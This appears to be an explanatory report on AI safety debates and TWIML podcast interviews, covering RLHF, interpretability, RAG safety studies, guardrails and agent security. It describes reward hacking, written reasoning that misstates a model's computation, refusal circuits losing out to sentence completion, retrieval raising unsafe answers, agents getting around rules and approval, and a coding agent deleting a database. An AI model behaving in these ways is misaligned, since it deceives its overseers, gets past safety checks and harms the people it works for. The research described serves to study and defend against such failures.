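Cause and effect are also hard to separate. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment boom and the fear of extinction. A better test would track grants, enforcement cases and committee time before and after the 2023 letters. For now, the claim that fear of extinction distracts from present harms looks wrong about the public and unproven about institutions.

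The two camps' concerns also overlap. When *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts for their top three worries over five years, they most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (27%), followed by concentrated power and disinformation, both of which Bengio raised on Charrington's show. People who fear catastrophe also have a practical reason to talk about nearer harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that extinction messages have failed to mobilise the public, while concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health.

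### Can anyone infer future abilities from present systems?

Bender objects to what she calls "citations to the future", the habit of excusing a product's faults by promising that a later version will fix them. She told KQED that nobody judges a car by the mileage of next year's model. Judging a product by its current version makes sense for a hospital buying software, but less sense for regulators, because new rules can take years to write and will apply to whatever systems exist by then.

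Schaeffer drew a more hopeful lesson from the work on measurement, saying in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that if AGI emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The steady progress Burnham described in 2026 fits this, though people would still have to act on the warning for it to be useful.

Events since 2023 have favoured those who expected rapid progress, but that does not confirm Bengio's prediction about loss of control. In UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026), Bender argues that current tools share little with the thinking, feeling machines of fiction. She may be right about feeling, but Bengio's argument does not depend on machines having feelings. Forecasts of specific dangerous abilities, published before a model is trained and checked afterwards, would be better evidence than either side's general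 impressions.

### Does uncertain danger justify restriction?

Bengio said in GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks* that even a small chance of an existential threat calls for tremendous caution. Kapoor's framework implies instead that people who want to restrict a model should first show what danger it adds. Hanna also wants regulation, but of a different kind. In 2023 she praised four US agencies for announcing that they could use their existing powers against discrimination and consumer harm from AI.

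The case for openness is partly scientific. Schaeffer and colleagues could test GPT-3's supposed leaps because the public had access to it, but they had to rely on published results for some other models. Restricting access also concentrates power, as Bengio concedes, but his strongest argument for restriction is that a release is permanent.

Trials could narrow this disagreement. Researchers could give novices a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task, compare how well they do with an open model, a closed model or only a search engine, and repeat the trial with each new generation of models. They could also measure how well safeguards survive tampering. Casper reported that filtering the training data made models about ten times more resistant, but that current methods withstood at most a couple of hundred steps of hostile retraining. That is too few to stop a determined user, which supports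 Bengio's caution about any model that gives novices substantial help with a weapon.

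## Guests who treat safety as a technical problem

Charrington was interviewing researchers about how to make AI safer more than five years before the open letters. On 29 November 2017 he released what he called a "nerd alert show", a conversation with Dario Amodei, who then led safety research at OpenAI. According to TWIML AI Podcast's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017), they discussed his team's two areas, robustness and alignment, and how to bring human judgement into reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behaviour.

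Amodei was already thinking about more capable systems. He told 80,000 Hours that July that OpenAI was working towards "a more general artificial intelligence and making it safe". According to the Council on Foreign Relations, he was OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded Anthropic, where he is now chief executive. He signed the extinction statement in 2023. TWIML's guest page for him lists only the 2017 episode.

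The notes for that interview don't mention extinction or any other catastrophe. Neither do the notes for seven later technical interviews, from Been Kim's in 2022 to Devvret Rishi's in 2026, although some of the work is directly relevant to Bengio's worries. Charrington or his guests may still have raised the subject on air.

### Training a model from human preferences

The notes also mention Amodei's research with Google DeepMind. That June, he and colleagues from both laboratories had published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which described a method for teaching a system a goal that nobody can write down exactly. The paper pointed out that it is hard to write a formula that rewards a robot for scrambling an egg. A rough formula can lead to reward hacking, which the paper connected to wider concerns about misaligned AI.

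Their method replaces the formula with people's choices:

1. The system acts in a video game or a simulated robot's body, and the researchers take clips of one or two seconds from what it does.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls it a tie or declines to compare them.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give more points to the kind of behaviour people prefer.
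4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the first system so that it earns more of these predicted points.
5. The new behaviour supplies new clips, and the process repeats.

If the reward model gives clip A a total of R(A) points and clip B a total of R(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

P(A preferred) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If two clips have equal totals, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a clip's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win. Training adjusts the points to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because they occasionally make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

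People had to judge less than 1% of the system's behaviour. Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT.

The reward model only estimates what people want, and a system can learn to exploit its errors. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons during training helped prevent this. A harder limit is that people must be able to recognise good behaviour. People can easily tell whether a robot has landed a backflip, but few would notice one security hole in ten thousand lines of code.

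### Finding and changing what a model knows

Interpretability is a way to check a system without relying only on its output. Been Kim, then at Google Brain, discussed the state of the field with Charrington on 9 May 2022. She wanted researchers to study, as scientific objects, AI systems both on their own and working with people, according to TWIML AI Podcast's *Studying Machine Intelligence with Been Kim* (2022). Her long-term aim was a language in which people could ask a system why it made a decision and get an explanation. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reported this aim from the conference talk behind the interview.

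Kim discussed understanding and collaboration, and the word "safety" doesn't appear in the notes. But one paper on the reading list warns that explanations produced after the fact may not reveal that a model relies on a misleading clue unless someone already suspects it. A safety inspector would have the same difficulty. An explanation that shows no fault is weak evidence that a model has none, unless researchers have shown that the explanation method finds faults they planted.

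Peter Hase, a doctoral student at the University of North Carolina, came on the show on 8 April 2024 to discuss interpretability and scalable oversight, the problem of judging work that is too hard to check. One hope is easy-to-hard generalisation, where a model trained on easy problems with reliable answers can also solve hard ones. Hase discussed this idea again in August 2024 in AXRP's *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*.

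The same effect could help attackers. According to the notes for the TWIML AI Podcast's *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in LLMs with Peter Hase* (2024), Hase and Charrington discussed how it might make releasing open models riskier. The notes don't include a reason, but a plausible one is that someone could train an open model on the easy parts of a dangerous task and then get its help with the hard parts. Of the seven later interviews, this one comes closest to Bengio's case for restricting access.

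Hase also wanted to delete sensitive information from a model's weights. Earlier research had traced facts to particular weights in the middle layers, but *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and Bansal, 2023) showed that editing weights elsewhere could change a fact. Where a fact seems to be stored is therefore a poor guide to where to edit it. A developer who wants to remove knowledge about weapons should attack the edited model to see whether the knowledge comes back.

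### Ameisen and circuit tracing

Emmanuel Ameisen, a research engineer at Anthropic, talked with Charrington for an hour and a half about ways to follow a model's computation from input to output. The interview came out on 14 April 2025, shortly after Anthropic published two papers on the subject. Ameisen was lead author of the one that introduced circuit tracing, according to Latent Space's *The Utility of Interpretability*.

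Training adjusts billions of numbers in an LLM until it performs well. Nobody writes the model's rules by hand, and the result doesn't come with an explanation. In O'Reilly's *Emmanuel Ameisen on LLM Interpretability*, a transcript from another podcast, Ameisen compared his work to biology, since researchers have to alter parts of a model and see what changes. Single artificial neurons are also poor units to study, because it usually takes a group of them to represent something recognisable, such as basketball.

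His team therefore replaced dense parts of the network, in which a great many neurons are active at once, with sparse ones that people can read. TWIML AI Podcast's *Exploring the "Biology" of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen* (2025) gives that outline. An automated summary of the recording, *Exploring the Biology of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen* (2025), adds how the training works. A second network learns to reproduce the original's internal numbers from a much larger menu of possible "features", with a heavy penalty for using many of them at once. In simplified form, it minimises:

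error in reproducing the original + λ × total activity of the features

A larger λ (the weight on the penalty) makes the result easier to read but usually less accurate. Researchers then run a lot of text through the model to see what activates each feature. If a feature responds to basketball and little else, they can switch it off and check whether the model stops talking about basketball. They can also trace which features activate or suppress others to get a circuit, a map of the steps between a question and its answer.

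An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, but in one poem, features for the rhyming word "rabbit" were active before the model had written the first word of the line that would end with it. The rest of the line then led up to that word. In the automated summary, a speaker who is evidently Ameisen calls this "reasoning backwards" from a candidate word. This is good evidence of planning over a short distance, but it is little evidence about whether a model could pursue a goal for weeks.

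Ameisen told O'Reilly about an experiment in which his team gave the model a patient's symptoms and asked it to name, in one word, the examination to order. Features for the symptoms activated features for two possible diseases, and these led to a test that would distinguish between them, all without the model writing any intermediate steps. The team also found features that respond to the same idea, such as a person being tall, in both English and French.

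Hallucination, in which a model confidently states something false, can result from a mismatch between recognising a name and recalling facts about it. Ameisen's team asked about the basketball player Michael Jordan and an invented person called Michael Batkin. By default, one group of neurons promotes the answer "I don't know". A famous name activates another group that signals recognition and turns the default off. If the recognition signal comes on by mistake, the model answers even though the separate circuit for recalling facts produces none. Researchers caused the same failure by forcing the recognition neurons on.

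The automated summary also quotes an explanation of why a model can start giving bomb instructions and then stop. One path through the network promotes a refusal, while a stronger one promotes finishing a grammatical sentence. The model continues "until it hits a period", and then apologises. A developer who knew this could train the model to break off mid-sentence, whereas just adding more examples of refusals might not fix the problem.

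**Unreliable explanations.** A model's written reasoning may not describe the computation that produced its answer. Ameisen told O'Reilly that when a calculation was too hard, a model sometimes wrote that it was doing the arithmetic while its internal activity showed that it was guessing from context. This finding matters most for safety because reading a model's reasoning is an easy way to watch for bad intentions, but it can't be the only way if the reasoning doesn't always match the computation.

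Circuit tracing has serious limits too. The sparse replacement only approximates the original model, so a map may leave out something important. Researchers can reduce that risk by changing features in the original and checking that its behaviour changes as the map predicts. Ameisen said that his team could see a model treat a name as familiar, but couldn't yet tell from its internals whether a particular statement about that person was true. Even when researchers diagnose a problem exactly, they usually have to train the model on different examples and hope that it learns the right lesson. When Ameisen spoke to O'Reilly, Anthropic's interpretability team was the main user of the tools, although the company had released a version for open models.

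"Safety" in this interview means understanding a system well enough to trust or correct it. According to TWIML's notes, the research supports Anthropic's safety strategy by deepening understanding of how these systems work, but the notes don't specify which dangers the strategy addresses. The research is clearly relevant to loss of control. Bengio fears an AI that hides its growing abilities, and a method that doesn't depend on the AI's own account would be one of the better ways to detect this. The published examples, such as a poem about a rabbit, are much easier cases because they involve no attempt to avoid detection.

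### Checks around a product

Companies can't wait for a full account of how LLMs work before using them, so Charrington's guests from industry treated safety as a property of the finished product, including the model and everything around it. He also interviewed Nicholas Carlini and Jonas Geiping about attacks on AI models, which test their robustness.

Shreya Rajpal, founder of Guardrails AI, appeared on the show on 18 September 2023. In TWIML AI Podcast's *Ensuring LLM Safety for Production Applications with Shreya Rajpal* (2023), safety means something close to correctness and reliability. Her company's open-source software has a catalogue of validators, programs that check a model's output before an application uses it. The MLSecOps Podcast's *Navigating the Challenges of LLMs* (2023) describes validators as adding guarantees of structure, type and quality. For example, a booking service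 could reject a reply with a missing or past date and ask the model again.

Such checks take few resources to run and work well when a rule is easy to state. They are much less reliable at catching a false claim in a correctly formatted reply. Rajpal and Charrington also discussed "closed-domain" hallucination, in which a model departs from the documents it was given.

Sarah Bird, who leads responsible AI products at Microsoft, described a larger operation in the TWIML AI Podcast episode *How Microsoft Scales Testing and Safety for Generative AI with Sarah Bird* (1 July 2024). Microsoft sponsored the episode, so it is better evidence of the company's approach than of how well that approach works. She described combining automated tests with human judgement and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. She also drew lessons from Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft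 withdrew within a day of its 2016 launch, after users got it to post racist messages, and from Bing Chat, which became hostile in some long conversations in 2023.

Bird favoured layers of defence that a company can change quickly when something unexpected happens. Two filters that each miss one attack in ten would together miss one in a hundred if their failures were independent. The failures may not be independent, since a disguised request that gets past one language model can get past another. Bird's view of safety covers fairness and security as well as harmful content. She explained in the CAIO Connect Podcast episode *Why Evaluators Will Define The Future of AI* why dealing with AI's present harms matters as much as dealing with future ones.

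### Why adding documents does not make a model safer

Sebastian Gehrmann, head of responsible AI in Bloomberg's technology office, said on the show on 21 May 2025 that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) does not necessarily make an LLM's answers safer, even when it draws on a trustworthy collection of documents. In RAG, software finds documents related to a question and gives them to the LLM along with the question. Companies use it to make answers more accurate and to show where they came from.

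An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, tested this with 5,592 harmful questions and eleven LLMs, comparing each model's answers with and without retrieval. Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without retrieval and 9.2% with it. About 95% of the retrieved texts were safe, so unsafe documents could not explain most of the increase, and even a safe model with safe documents could produce an unsafe answer.

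One possible cause is that a harmless text on a related subject leads a model to use dangerous knowledge it already has. Another is that safety training on short prompts may not hold up when a model receives thousands of extra words. Gehrmann and Charrington discussed this second idea, according to an automated summary of the episode, also called *RAG Risks* (2025).

A later experiment distinguished between these explanations. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) wrote harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and put 346 of them to five open models. Each model received the questions with no documents, with a set of documents that included the answer, with related documents that lacked it, and with random harmless documents. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions each model answered correctly.

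| Model | No documents | Answer included | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Correct answers are not always harmful, so three automated judges also rated the responses, and at least two had to agree to label one unsafe. Every model was most harmful when a document contained the answer and least harmful with random documents. Related documents raised the rate of harm for Phi and Qwen, but not for the other three models.

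This suggests that length alone doesn't explain the result, although some models given random documents may have just reported that the answer wasn't there. It supports the idea that harmless texts can trigger harmful answers only for certain models. The largest danger was that a text acceptable to publish, such as an encyclopaedia article, can still contain the detail a malicious user needs, so labelling documents "safe" in advance is of limited use.

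Developers therefore need to test the whole system with the documents it will use. In tests by An and colleagues, some existing red-teaming methods worked less well on models with retrieval, so a company that reuses its old tests could easily get a falsely reassuring result.

Gehrmann was also concerned about finance. TWIML AI Podcast's *RAG Risks* (2025) includes his list of safety categories specific to the industry. A general filter may block bomb-making instructions but let through improper investment advice. In the automated summary, a speaker who must be Gehrmann calls safety in heavily regulated fields "a governance problem" that technologists can't solve alone. He wanted people from varied backgrounds to do the red teaming, because AI engineers tend to think of similar questions.

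### Agents that act across business systems

A validator or filter can stop a bad answer before anyone sees it, but an agent that sends messages and changes records can do damage before it answers. Devvret Rishi, who runs the AI business of the data-security company Rubrik, discussed this with Charrington on 16 June 2026.

According to TWIML AI Podcast's *Why AI Agents Break the GenAI Security Model with Devvret Rishi* (2026), many companies rely on prewritten rules and a person who approves risky actions. Rishi argued that agents can find surprising ways around the rules, and that approval can become "security theater" when there are too many requests. If agents request approval 1,000 times an hour, a single reviewer has 3.6 seconds for each request. Christiano's contractors took about that long to choose between two clips of a simulated robot, which is far easier than deciding whether to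 change a customer database.

Rishi wanted companies to record what agents do, enforce policies while the agents are working, and be able to undo mistakes. A small language model could compare each proposed action with company policy, so that people see only the doubtful cases. In August, Rishi's employer, Rubrik, announced a product that controls an agent's access one action at a time, as SiliconANGLE's *Agentic governance adapts as autonomous actors enter production* (2026) reported. Rishi was therefore describing a problem that Rubrik sells a solution to, and 12 of the 28 items on the episode's reading list are about Rubrik or its products. The list also includes a news story about a coding agent that deleted a start-up's database.

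His diagnosis is still convincing. The remedies work best against errors that a company can detect and reverse. Restoring a deleted database from a backup is routine, but nobody can take back private data after it leaks. An AI that checks another AI may also miss the same errors, so important permissions still need hard limits that neither system can change.

Safety here means keeping an agent within its authority and limiting the damage if it exceeds that authority. In the notes, this applies only to business systems. But an agent that works around its controls is a small-scale example of the loss of control Bengio described to the UN three months later. Companies that log and restrict their agents' actions will be better able to notice a serious case.
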